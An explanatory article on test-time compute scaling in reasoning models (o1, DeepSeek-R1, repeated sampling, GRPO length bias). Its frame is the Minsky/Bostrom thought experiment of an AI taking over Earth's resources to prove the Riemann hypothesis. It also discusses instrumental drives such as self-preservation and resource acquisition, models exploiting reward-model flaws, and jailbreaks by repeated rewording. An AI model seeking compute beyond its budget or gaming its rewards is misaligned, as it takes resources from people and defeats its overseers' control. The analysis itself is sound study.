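# Test-time compute scaling in reasoning models and the appetite for compute

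## Reasoning models, test-time compute and the Riemann hypothesis thought experiment

Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses while it works on a task. Since 2024, increasing it has been one of the main ways to get better answers from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When the developer or user lets the same model think for longer or try more times, it solves problems it would otherwise have got wrong. On many tests, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points to the score.

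Anyone with a hard enough problem therefore has a reason to want more computers. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an extreme case of this long before reasoning models existed. In his story, a machine set to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for the job. AI helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026 without any such takeover. The story is still useful because it isolates the conditions under which a wish for more compute would have no limit, and one can look for those conditions in real cases.

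### Computing an answer

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, about three quarters of an English word on average, and companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. To write an answer, the model uses all the text so far to calculate how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each token requires another pass through the model's network, so an answer ten times as long needs roughly ten times the compute, or somewhat more.

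A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before settling on an answer. The model can write down an intermediate result and build on it, since each new token depends on the ones before. At first, researchers got models to write these chains by asking for them in the prompt. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers then trained models to reason at length. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. Some have a setting for how long they think. A model's token budget is the maximum number of tokens it may use on one task.

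Compute spent on training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and every later user benefits. Test-time compute does not change the parameters, so it must be spent again on each question. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) compares the two to an organisation giving its staff more years of training or more time for each task.

In practice the two kinds of spending overlap. In a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that much of the purpose of a costly reasoning model is to produce training data for its successor. When a model finds the right answer after a long search, the developer can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the shortened reasoning. Each answer therefore has a lasting benefit for the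 developer, who may sensibly pay far more for it than a customer would.

### Serial and parallel scaling

There are two basic ways to use more compute on a question. One is serial scaling, in which the model makes a single, longer attempt. For example, to find two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 2,021, the model might divide 2,021 by each prime number in turn. It would succeed at the fourteenth prime, 43, because 43 × 47 = 2,021. If it reached its token limit after ten divisions, it would have no answer.

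In parallel scaling, the model makes many separate attempts, and some procedure then chooses among them. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, or about 65% for ten attempts and 88% for twenty. Choosing is easy here because one multiplication shows whether a guess is correct. A majority vote would do much worse, because it would pick the wrong answer if most attempts concluded that 2,021 is prime.

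Hariri and colleagues point out that a single long attempt that starts from a misconception can recover only if the model revises its own work. When a model makes many attempts, one must be chosen, and an imperfect checker passes more wrong answers as the number of candidates grows, so the final result can get worse with more compute. Hariri and colleagues define a scaling curve as the expected score at each compute budget, so the curve can fall as well as rise. They also describe another family of methods that compare unfinished attempts and drop the unpromising ones early. Many practical systems combine these approaches.

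Mathematical proof suits parallel scaling unusually well because software can check a formal proof line by line. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is therefore a good goal for a thought experiment about an unlimited appetite for compute.

### What a logarithmic axis does

Charts of test-time compute nearly always have a logarithmic horizontal axis. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal additions: $1, $2, $3. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiplications, so that $1, $10, $100 and $1,000 sit at even intervals. A straight line on such a chart has the formula

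S = a + b · log₁₀ C

where S is the score, C the compute or its cost, a the score at a cost of one unit, and b the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. This is log-linear scaling. Take a = 30 and b = 10. A dollar per task then buys 30 points, $10 buys 40, $100 buys 50 and $1,000 buys 60. The line climbs steadily, but the first ten extra points cost $9, the next ten cost $90, and the ten after that cost $900.

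Forethought warns that a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis makes progress look better than it is, because costs are growing exponentially. Readers are more used to a logarithmic vertical axis, where a straight line means exponential progress and looks more modest than it is. The straight line also cannot continue indefinitely, because no score can pass 100%. Over a wide enough range the curve is S-shaped, and the straight part is its middle.

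Plain repetition produces much the same curve. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper that Forethought discusses, ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best solution. Between scores of about 20% and 80%, the results looked close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. A straight line is therefore not enough by itself to distinguish skilful reasoning from brute force. If the whole line shifts to the left, the compute needed for a given score has fallen by a constant factor. A steeper line or a higher ceiling is a bigger achievement. In game-playing programs, for instance, a technique called alpha-beta pruning skips sequences of play that cannot affect the choice of move. This halves the exponent in the amount of compute the search needs, which doubles the slope.

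### Minsky's machine and Bostrom's

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. The function is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. A machine whose goal is to solve this problem needs almost nothing from the world except computation.

We know Minsky's version of the story only from other people's accounts. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig summarize it in one sentence of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, saying that a program built to settle the hypothesis could eventually seize the whole planet's resources to make itself better supercomputers. *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, a short wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, names Minsky only as the possible originator.

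The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people, treats the thought experiment more fully. Bostrom credits Minsky, by way of the textbook, and enlarges the scale. In his version, an AI whose final goal is to evaluate the hypothesis, by proof or disproof, converts the Solar System into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. This includes the bodies of the people who once wanted the answer. Bostrom calls this kind of failure infrastructure profusion. The answer is exactly what the designers asked for and harms nobody, but building the hardware to find it does all the damage.

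The story rests on the idea of an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Bostrom argues that a few instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal, so we can expect them even in agents whose final goals have nothing in common. His list includes self-preservation, better thinking, better technology and the acquisition of resources, and computing power helps with several of these. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, made a similar case in 2007 and 2008. He called these tendencies "basic drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, which people can lack even when they pursue an instrumental goal such as filing a tax return.

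The machine's behaviour follows only if several things are true together.

1. The agent cares only about the proof. Bostrom holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and that a goal such as calculating the digits of pi is technically much easier to build in than concern for human welfare. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that such scenarios read a domineering male psychology into machines, and that being smart is different from wanting something; Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 12* (2014), notes for an online reading group on the book, includes the passage. Bostrom agrees with the second half of this. The first half misses the story, in which the machine has no wish to dominate anyone and people are simply made of usable matter.

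2. More compute always helps. Log-linear scaling meets this condition in a weak form, since each extra dollar buys less than the one before but still buys something. Real returns can be poorer. Gwern compares search at answering time to a stimulant, which raises the score at once and then stops working, and adds that if search alone were enough, someone would have solved chess in the 1960s. Past some point an agent needs a better method more than it needs more machines, though finding the method may take compute as well.

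3. Compute costs the agent nothing it cares about. Take the line from the example above and a buyer to whom each point is worth $5. This buyer should stop at about $22 per task, where one more dollar brings in one dollar's worth of score. If a point is worth $50, the stopping place moves to about $217. It disappears altogether only for an agent that does not mind spending.

4. The agent can acquire compute by itself. Bostrom assumes a superintelligence with a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to override everyone else. He grants that agents without a cheap way of getting resources, or with rivals of similar strength, may often find expansion not worth its cost. Companies that buy compute today are in that position.

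5. Nothing makes it stop. No person or rule interrupts the machine, and neither does success. This last part is surprising, because a proof, unlike a supply of paperclips, is something one can finish.

### Why finding the proof might not end the run

Bostrom makes the argument with an AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. The AI would not necessarily stop at a million, because a careful reasoner never assigns a probability of exactly one to a claim about the world, including the claim that it has reached its goal. It might have miscounted, or its memories might be false. If it has nothing better to do, it gains a little by making a few more paperclips, counting again, or building more hardware to think about what it could have overlooked.

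Let ε be the probability the agent assigns to having failed without noticing, and let δ be the chance that one more check would find the failure and let the agent fix it. Count success as 1 and failure as 0. Stopping immediately has an expected value of 1 − ε, and checking once more raises that to 1 − ε + εδ. The gain, εδ, may be tiny but it is positive, so an agent with no penalty for checking will keep checking.

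The same doubt applies to a proof. Even if the theorem is certain, the agent may be wrong to believe that it holds a correct proof, because its checking program could have a bug or its memory could be corrupt. More computers would allow more independent checks.

The argument depends on the third premise more than it may seem. Suppose that ε starts at 1%, that each check would catch half of any remaining failures, and that a check uses resources worth one millionth as much as success. The thirteenth check is then the last one worth making. Checking ends quickly even when the resources it uses have very little value. The argument does rule out relying on the goal alone to end it.

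Bostrom considers several obvious fixes. If the agent is asked for exactly a million paperclips, it stops making extra ones but keeps recounting those it has. Asking for any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000 has the same problem, because the agent can still doubt that the total is in range. Another option is to build an agent that accepts the first plan with, say, a 95% chance of success. Bostrom replies that the first plan it finds might be the one that maximizes the chance of success, which includes building galaxy-sized computers. This reply is weaker than the others because it shows that the threshold doesn't guarantee safety but says little about how likely the bad plan is. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2014, did not know what to make of this part of the book, because it is so hard to say which outlandish possibilities to take seriously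 in a superintelligence. Bostrom concludes only that solutions may exist, and that it is much easier to believe one has found a solution than to find one.

Grace mentions some kinds of goal that might avoid the problem, including goals with short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil. Her readers proposed capping the energy or processing cycles the machine may use, and one commented that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a maximizer that never finished. A token budget is one such cap. It ends the run even if some doubt about the answer remains, provided the model cannot get compute elsewhere.

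### Who has the appetite

In the thought experiment, a single machine has the goal of finding the proof, decides how much compute to use and acquires that compute. In real systems, different parties usually fill these roles, and "appetite for compute" can refer to any of three things.

The appetite for compute may be the buyer's. Users and companies pay for more compute because they value the better answers more than the money. Training can also produce something like an appetite, without any actual desire for compute. If long chains of thought end in correct answers more often than short ones, and training rewards correct answers, then training will favor long chains of thought, even if no one intended it to. Finally, the model itself might try to get more compute than its operators gave it, as an instrumental goal, because more would help with the task. Only this last case resembles Minsky's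 machine. A huge computing bill is evidence about the buyer, and a very long chain of thought is mainly evidence about training.

Four questions help to tell these apart in a given case: whose resources the compute uses, who sets the budget, how the returns change as the budget grows, and what ends the run. The machine in the story uses everyone else's resources and sets its own budget, and its returns shrink without ever reaching zero. Bostrom expects an unopposed superintelligence with such a goal to stop gathering matter only when the expansion of the universe has put the rest out of reach, which would take billions of years.

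## OpenAI's o1 and the straight line on a logarithmic chart

Public discussion of the straight line began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) includes two charts of the model's accuracy on a mathematics exam. One plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and software rewards good attempts, and the other plots it against the compute the trained model used while answering. In both charts, accuracy rises in a nearly straight line against a logarithmic compute axis.

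The exam was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which strong high-school students in the United States take to qualify for the national olympiad. It has 15 problems, most of which need several steps of algebra or counting. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) points out that whole-number answers also make grading simple.

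The compute axes have no numbers, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much compute any point used. The leftmost dot could stand for a hundred tokens or ten thousand. The tick marks do show that each chart covers about a hundredfold range. Over that range, accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80% on the test-time chart and from roughly 33% to 66% on the training chart. Tenfold more test-time compute therefore raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points, nearly twice as much as tenfold more reinforcement learning.

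Both charts plot "pass@1" on the vertical axis. This is the share of problems the model gets right when it gives one answer to each, so the test-time chart shows the effect of longer single attempts. For the headline scores, OpenAI set o1 to its maximum thinking time and also tried parallel scaling, by taking a vote among 64 answers. The table compares o1 with o1-preview, an early version, and GPT-4o, an older model without the reasoning training. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

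| Test | Model | One answer | Vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| AIME 2024 | o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | o1-preview | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | o1 | 77.3% | 78.0% |

(The announcement's text gives GPT-4o a slightly higher AIME score, 12%.) Taking a vote among 64 samples from o1, instead of using a single sample, added nine points on AIME, or about five points per tenfold increase in samples. Longer thinking had added far more on the chart, but o1 was already thinking for as long as it could when the vote was added, and it had less room left to improve. On the science questions, the vote added almost nothing.

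OpenAI also drew 1,000 samples per AIME problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function, a second model trained to judge which answers are likely to be right. This raised the score from 83% to 93%, or 13.9 problems out of 15, which would put a student among the top 500 in the country. The gain came with two changes, more samples and a better way of choosing among them.

An outside test followed a day later. ARC Prize runs a competition based on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy and language models at the time found very hard. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o1 needed 70 hours for the 400 public puzzles, while GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each needed 30 minutes. o1-preview solved 21.2% of the puzzles, far more than OpenAI's older GPT-4o, at 9%, but almost the same as Claude, at 21%. ARC Prize's figures for average time per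 puzzle show a smaller gap, 4.2 minutes against 0.3, and it does not explain the discrepancy.

ARC Prize concluded that a single benchmark score no longer means much for a model like o1, because the score depends on how much compute the tester allows. OpenAI had set one level of compute for its customers and had not disclosed what it was.

### Where the line comes from

The arithmetic of repeated guessing explains why plain repetition produces such a line. Suppose that a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ on each attempt, that the attempts are independent, and that someone can recognise a correct answer. As before, it solves the problem at least once in k attempts with probability

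1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

The expected score on a test is the average of this quantity over its problems. For example, a test might have four problems whose chances of success per attempt are 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

| Chance per attempt | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
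| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| **Average** | **0.15** | **0.44** | **0.68** | **0.91** | **1.00** |

No single row is close to a straight line. The model rarely solves a problem until k approaches 1/p, and then almost certainly solves it within another tenfold increase. The average is nearly straight because each tenfold increase in k lets the model solve roughly one more problem, which is a quarter of this test.

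The line is roughly straight because the problems differ in difficulty. If all four had p = 0.01, the average would go from 0.01 at one attempt to 0.10 at ten, 0.63 at a hundred and 1.00 at a thousand. Replacing the four problems with one of average difficulty would also give the wrong result. The average chance per attempt is about 0.15, and a single problem with that chance would be solved within ten attempts 81% of the time, while the true figure for the test is 44%. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, avoid this error by modelling the whole distribution of difficulties. They calculate that a developer who knows users will sample a model many times should build a smaller one and train it for much longer than under the usual rules, because each sample then takes less compute.

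The line must end once the model has solved every problem it can. In the example, the last tenfold increase, from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts, adds only nine points because only one problem was still partly unsolved. Adding a fifth problem at p = 0.0001 would keep the score on the line for one more tenfold increase. If the model could never solve the fifth problem, the score would level off at 80% no matter how many attempts it made.

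This explanation is less certain for o1's own chart, because that chart shows one long attempt per problem. OpenAI says o1 learned to notice its mistakes and try another approach when the current one fails. A long chain of thought may therefore contain many attempts that the model checks itself, and roughly the same arithmetic would apply. But a later attempt can build on an earlier one or carry over its error, so the attempts are not independent, and the real curve could be better or worse than the formula predicts.

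The arithmetic also applies to Minsky's machine, which has only one problem to solve. While k is much smaller than 1/p, the chance of success is close to k times p, and doubling the attempts nearly doubles it. With p = 0.001, 100 attempts give a 9.5% chance and 200 give 18.1%. Returns hardly diminish until success is likely, so such a machine has a stronger reason to want more compute than a logarithmic chart suggests. But the machine would not know p. If it thought p equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between one in ten and one in a billion, its overall chance of success would follow the same averaging formula as a test with many problems, so each tenfold increase in attempts would again add about the same amount.

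### Ten thousand attempts per problem

For comparison, Forethought used a study of plain repetition, *Large Language Monkeys*, which came out two months before o1. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in mathematics and programming, and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved.

The models were weak even for their time, and some improved greatly with repeated attempts. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on programming contests. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs and feature requests from software projects, a DeepSeek coding model went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt result was 43%. Repeated attempts with a weaker model could also be cheaper than one attempt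 with a stronger model. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

Brown and colleagues compared models from the same family and found S-shaped curves with similar slopes but different starting points. The formula could explain this. If a better model is ten times as likely to solve each hard problem on any one attempt, it needs a tenth of the attempts to reach a given score, so its curve is the weaker model's curve moved one tenfold step to the left. The pattern had exceptions. One Llama model's results on formal proofs fitted the predicted curve badly, and none of the Pythia models solved a single programming contest problem in 10,000 attempts.

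Brown and colleagues described the curve without deriving it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, supplied the derivation. They started from a puzzle. On any one problem the chance of still having no solution shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, which is very fast. Across a whole test, though, progress follows a much slower law:

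−log S(k) ≈ a · k⁻ᵇ

Here S(k) is the average success rate after k attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Once most problems are solved, the left-hand side nearly equals the share still unsolved.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this law holds exactly when the density of very hard problems, those with p near 0, is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. Each further tenfold step in difficulty then contains 10⁻ᵇ times as many problems as the step before. If b were 0.3, each step would hold half as many, and each tenfold increase in attempts would halve the unsolved share, from 40% to 20% to 10%. As b approaches zero, the numbers of problems in each step become equal, as they are for the three hardest problems in the table above, and the curve straightens.

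The theory also explains a case in which the law fails. Besides the mathematics data, Schaeffer and colleagues examined jailbreaking, in which an attacker repeatedly rewords a harmful request until a model complies. For most models, the attacker's success rate rose slowly, in line with the law. For Llama 3 8B it rose faster, because every request in the set succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, leaving no tail of very hard cases to slow the average.

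Someone who measures how difficulty is spread can also forecast the curve without computing all of it. In tests on artificial data, this method needed between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the compute that ordinary curve-fitting needed to reach the same accuracy.

### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

Everything so far depends on being able to tell which attempt succeeded. Software can do much of this checking for computer programs and formal proofs, but usually not for ordinary mathematics questions. Brown and colleagues measured how much this matters, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then chose one answer per problem without looking at the solutions, either by majority vote or with a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. With the same hundredfold increase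 in compute, the best of these methods improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Such methods levelled off somewhere between 100 and several hundred samples. Voting levels off because, as with 2,021, when a wrong answer is the most common one, more votes only make it more certain to win. This may be part of the reason voting helped o1 on AIME, where mistakes can scatter over a thousand possible answers, but hardly at all on GPQA Diamond, where there are only four.

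The reward models' failure is more surprising. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had led to correct answers on easier problems, and over 90% of them followed valid steps, so a better reward model should have been able to pick out many of the correct solutions. OpenAI's scoring function seems to have done this, at least on AIME, although the company has not said how it works.

OpenAI ran essentially the same comparison on the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. It entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming, under the human contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem. The system averaged 156 points when it chose its 50 submissions at random, and scored 213 when it used tests and a scoring function to choose them. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, without having to choose, because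 the contest's own grader did the checking. Human contestants don't get 10,000 tries, so comparing that score with the medallists' isn't fair.

Automatic checkers make mistakes too. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could pass a solution on one run and fail it on another. Hariri and colleagues warned about this kind of imperfect checker. In the programming contest set, Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 problems had supposedly correct reference solutions that failed the tests.

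A checker therefore greatly affects how much compute is worth buying. A buyer who can only take a vote among the model's answers has little reason to pay for more than a few hundred samples. With a proof checker, the same buyer may have reason to pay for millions, if the model has some real chance of finding the proof.

### The charge of brute force

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote the Forethought essay on logarithmic charts, thinks that people were too impressed by o1's chart. Costs that rise exponentially for steady gains are the "characteristic signature of brute force", and computer scientists often treat them as a sign that a problem, or the current way of attacking it, is intractable. Ord still bets that o1 did better than mere guessing, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop. The line alone is not enough to tell, so he wants companies to plot brute force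 and human performance on the same axes. The evaluation group METR had done this for people in a study of machine-learning research tasks, and the human line was steeper than any model's.

ARC Prize had noticed the resemblance in its first report on o1. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had already scored 43% on ARC-AGI by having GPT-4o write 2,048 small programs for each puzzle and testing them on the puzzle's worked examples. Greenblatt's accuracy rose in the same log-linear way, and the 43% was twice o1-preview's score from a single attempt. ARC Prize estimates that a search without any AI can solve at least half of the puzzles, but that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle.

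One reply is that reasoning models reach scores that their predecessors could not reach with any realistic amount of compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* says of o1's successor, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." Taken literally, this is too strong, because a model that gives every possible answer some tiny probability will eventually find the right one. But o1's AIME results support the practical point, since a single answer from o1 scored 74.4%, compared with 13.4% for voting among 64 answers from GPT-4o.

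GPT-4o had no perfect checker in that comparison, and one might have helped it a good deal. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a study from Microsoft, gave ordinary models many attempts and a perfect checker. They came close to the average performance of the best reasoning models of the day on some tasks, but a large gap remained on others even after very many attempts. So brute force could account for part of what reasoning models do, and how large a part depends on the task. The study also found that using more tokens did not reliably raise accuracy on the harder problems.

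Another reply is to treat reasoning training as an invention and try to measure its effect. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that OpenAI would have needed about nine times as much compute for GPT-4o's basic training to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Estimates for other models and tests range from 1 to 100 times, centred on about 10, and Epoch AI stresses that they are uncertain. Using two Anthropic models, it attributes about half of the gain to the training itself and half to longer thinking.

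Ord reworked those data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* and came to a different split. He objected that even with its thinking mode switched off, the reasoning model wrote chains about twice as long as the older model's, so he compared the two at equal length. On a set of hard mathematics problems, training raised the score by 6 points at the same number of tokens, and longer chains added another 28. On GPQA Diamond the figures were 9 and 15, and on a mock version of AIME they were 4 and 45. Longer thinking accounted for 63% to 92% of the improvement. These estimates rest on one pair of models and on the assumption that the newer one is the older one plus reasoning training.

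The two sides disagree less than the percentages suggest. Ord accepts that training taught the model to make good use of chains up to 30 times as long, and without that training the older model could not have gained the 28 points just by thinking for longer. Agarwal and colleagues compared short and long attempts at the same problems, and their results support this, with some exceptions. On hard problems, Qwen3-235B, a model without reasoning training, got 51% of its short attempts right but only 20% of its long ones. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, got 22% of its short attempts right and 45% of its long ones. Yet three of the six reasoning models did no better with long attempts, even on hard problems. The models also chose their own lengths, so an attempt may be long because it had gone wrong.

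The ability to turn extra tokens into correct answers was new, and longer chains do not automatically bring it. Ord's objection still holds because it is about the cost of each use. The longer chain can be up to 30 times as expensive, and having more customers does not spread that cost.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* questions whether a growing bill is a bad sign. A model that moves from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks will use about ten times as many tokens, just as a person would need ten times the hours. Rising costs are worrying when they grow as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task, because the model then gets closer to being more expensive than a person. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first, harmless kind, but this is more a hypothesis than a measurement, because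 the data used to illustrate the argument is invented.

Ord has since narrowed the claim. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* (2026), he explains that his doubts about test-time compute concern exploding costs. He would not be surprised if METR's measurements of the length of tasks models can complete kept rising, partly because of higher spending on each task. A benchmark that ignores cost could keep improving while the problem he describes gets worse.

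## DeepSeek-R1 and how training teaches a model to think longer

Training can ignore how much compute a model uses, just as a benchmark can. OpenAI had published o1's results but said little about how it trained the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For reasoning problems, the reward depended on whether an answer was correct and properly formatted, not on how many tokens the model had used. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a version of the work in *Nature* that September, as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

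R1-Zero is the clearest example of a model learning to think longer through training. DeepSeek trained this experimental version of R1 to reason using only reinforcement learning, then used some of its output to train R1.

### The recipe for R1-Zero

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned only to continue text. Developers usually train such a model on worked examples next. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it suspected human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. It prompted the model to reason first and then answer, putting each part between its own pair of tags, but did not specify how to reason or for how long.

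Training then repeated four steps.

1. The model writes 16 separate answers to the same question. For most of the run, each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long.
2. Software checks the answers. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does using the tags properly.
3. The software works out how much better or worse each answer did than the others in its group. This number is the answer's advantage.
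4. An update to the parameters makes the text of above-average answers more likely and the text of below-average answers less likely. Two restraints keep any one update small and stop the model from drifting far from a recent copy of itself.

Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model for reasoning problems because it had seen models exploit mistakes in such reward models during long training runs. Each update used 512 answers, 16 for each of 32 questions, so the 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million answers in total. The run took 198 hours on 512 chips and cost about $202,000 at rental prices, excluding the cost of the original model.

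The comparison in the third step gives the method its name, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards spread around their average. A simplified example, which ignores the reward for tags and scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0, shows how this formula can teach a model to think longer. Eight of the 16 answers are short and eight are long, and two of the short ones and four of the long ones are correct. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The advantages add up to −2.07 for the short answers and +2.07 for the long ones. The update will therefore make long answers more likely, even though the reward doesn't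 depend on length. If short and long answers had been correct equally often, both totals would have been zero.

The totals would be the same whether the long answers used twice or a hundred times as many tokens as the short ones. Under this formula, the model also learns nothing from a question if all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, because no answer's score then differs from the average.

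### What happened during training

On AIME 2024, the exam OpenAI had used for o1, R1-Zero's accuracy with one answer per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A majority vote among 16 answers raised it to 86.7%, a gain of about nine points, the same as o1's gain from a vote among 64.

Meanwhile the average answer to a training question grew steadily, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The old limit had probably cut some useful reasoning short.

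The content of the reasoning changed too. DeepSeek counted words that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. Some increase is expected when answers get longer, but "wait" followed its own pattern. It hardly appeared early on, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000, around the time DeepSeek raised the limit.

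In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained. They found a fair amount of such self-correction before R1-Zero's training began. R1-Zero corrected itself more often, but the answers in which it did so were not necessarily more accurate.

### Where the extra length comes from

DeepSeek's early experiments complicate the explanation that the worked example suggests for the growth in length, because they show that answers can grow longer with little benefit. The company first tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers grew longer but also more repetitive, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. A later attempt with a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did work.

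Liu and colleagues found one possible reason in the loss, the formula that turns advantages into changes to the model. In their formulation of GRPO, the loss divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, which changes how strongly the update acts on each token.

Take a group of two answers, one correct and one wrong. The rewards are 1 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Dividing by length gives the push on each token:

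| Answer | Length in tokens | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 | +0.001 |
| Correct | 10,000 | +0.0001 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.001 |
| Wrong | 10,000 | −0.0001 |

A wrong answer that is ten times as long is penalised only a tenth as much per token. Among correct answers, the same effect favours short ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that answers therefore tend to get shorter when the model is usually right and longer when it is usually wrong. A model trained on problems that are too hard for it will drift towards long wrong answers.

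To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, once with GRPO and once with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which omits the divisions by length and standard deviation. Answers got longer in both runs while the rewards were rising, but after the rewards levelled off, only the GRPO model's answers kept growing. On test problems, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Some of the growth in length was therefore useful, or at least accompanied improvement, and some came from how GRPO calculates the loss. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports the same bias and attributes much of it to training on wrong answers, because a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than one trained only on right ones.

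It is less clear how far this applies to R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the loss printed in *DeepSeek-R1* has no division by length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* also describes the bias as fairly minor in GRPO, because the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance, and finds it more serious in a related method called GSPO. Although the bias explains overlong wrong answers well, it is a poor explanation for the whole rise in R1-Zero's thinking time, which came with a fivefold rise in accuracy.

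How the method keeps the model close to its reference copy may have mattered as much. PPO, an older method that GRPO was designed to simplify, penalizes the model at every token for departing from that copy. DeepSeek notes that these penalties add up over a long answer and may keep answers from growing. GRPO also restrains the model, but in a way that avoids this accumulation.

Minsky's story depends partly on the agent losing nothing it cares about when it uses more compute. R1-Zero's training met that condition on a small scale, because the reward did not penalize extra tokens up to the length limit. Using 30,000 tokens to gain a slightly better chance of being right therefore increased the expected reward.

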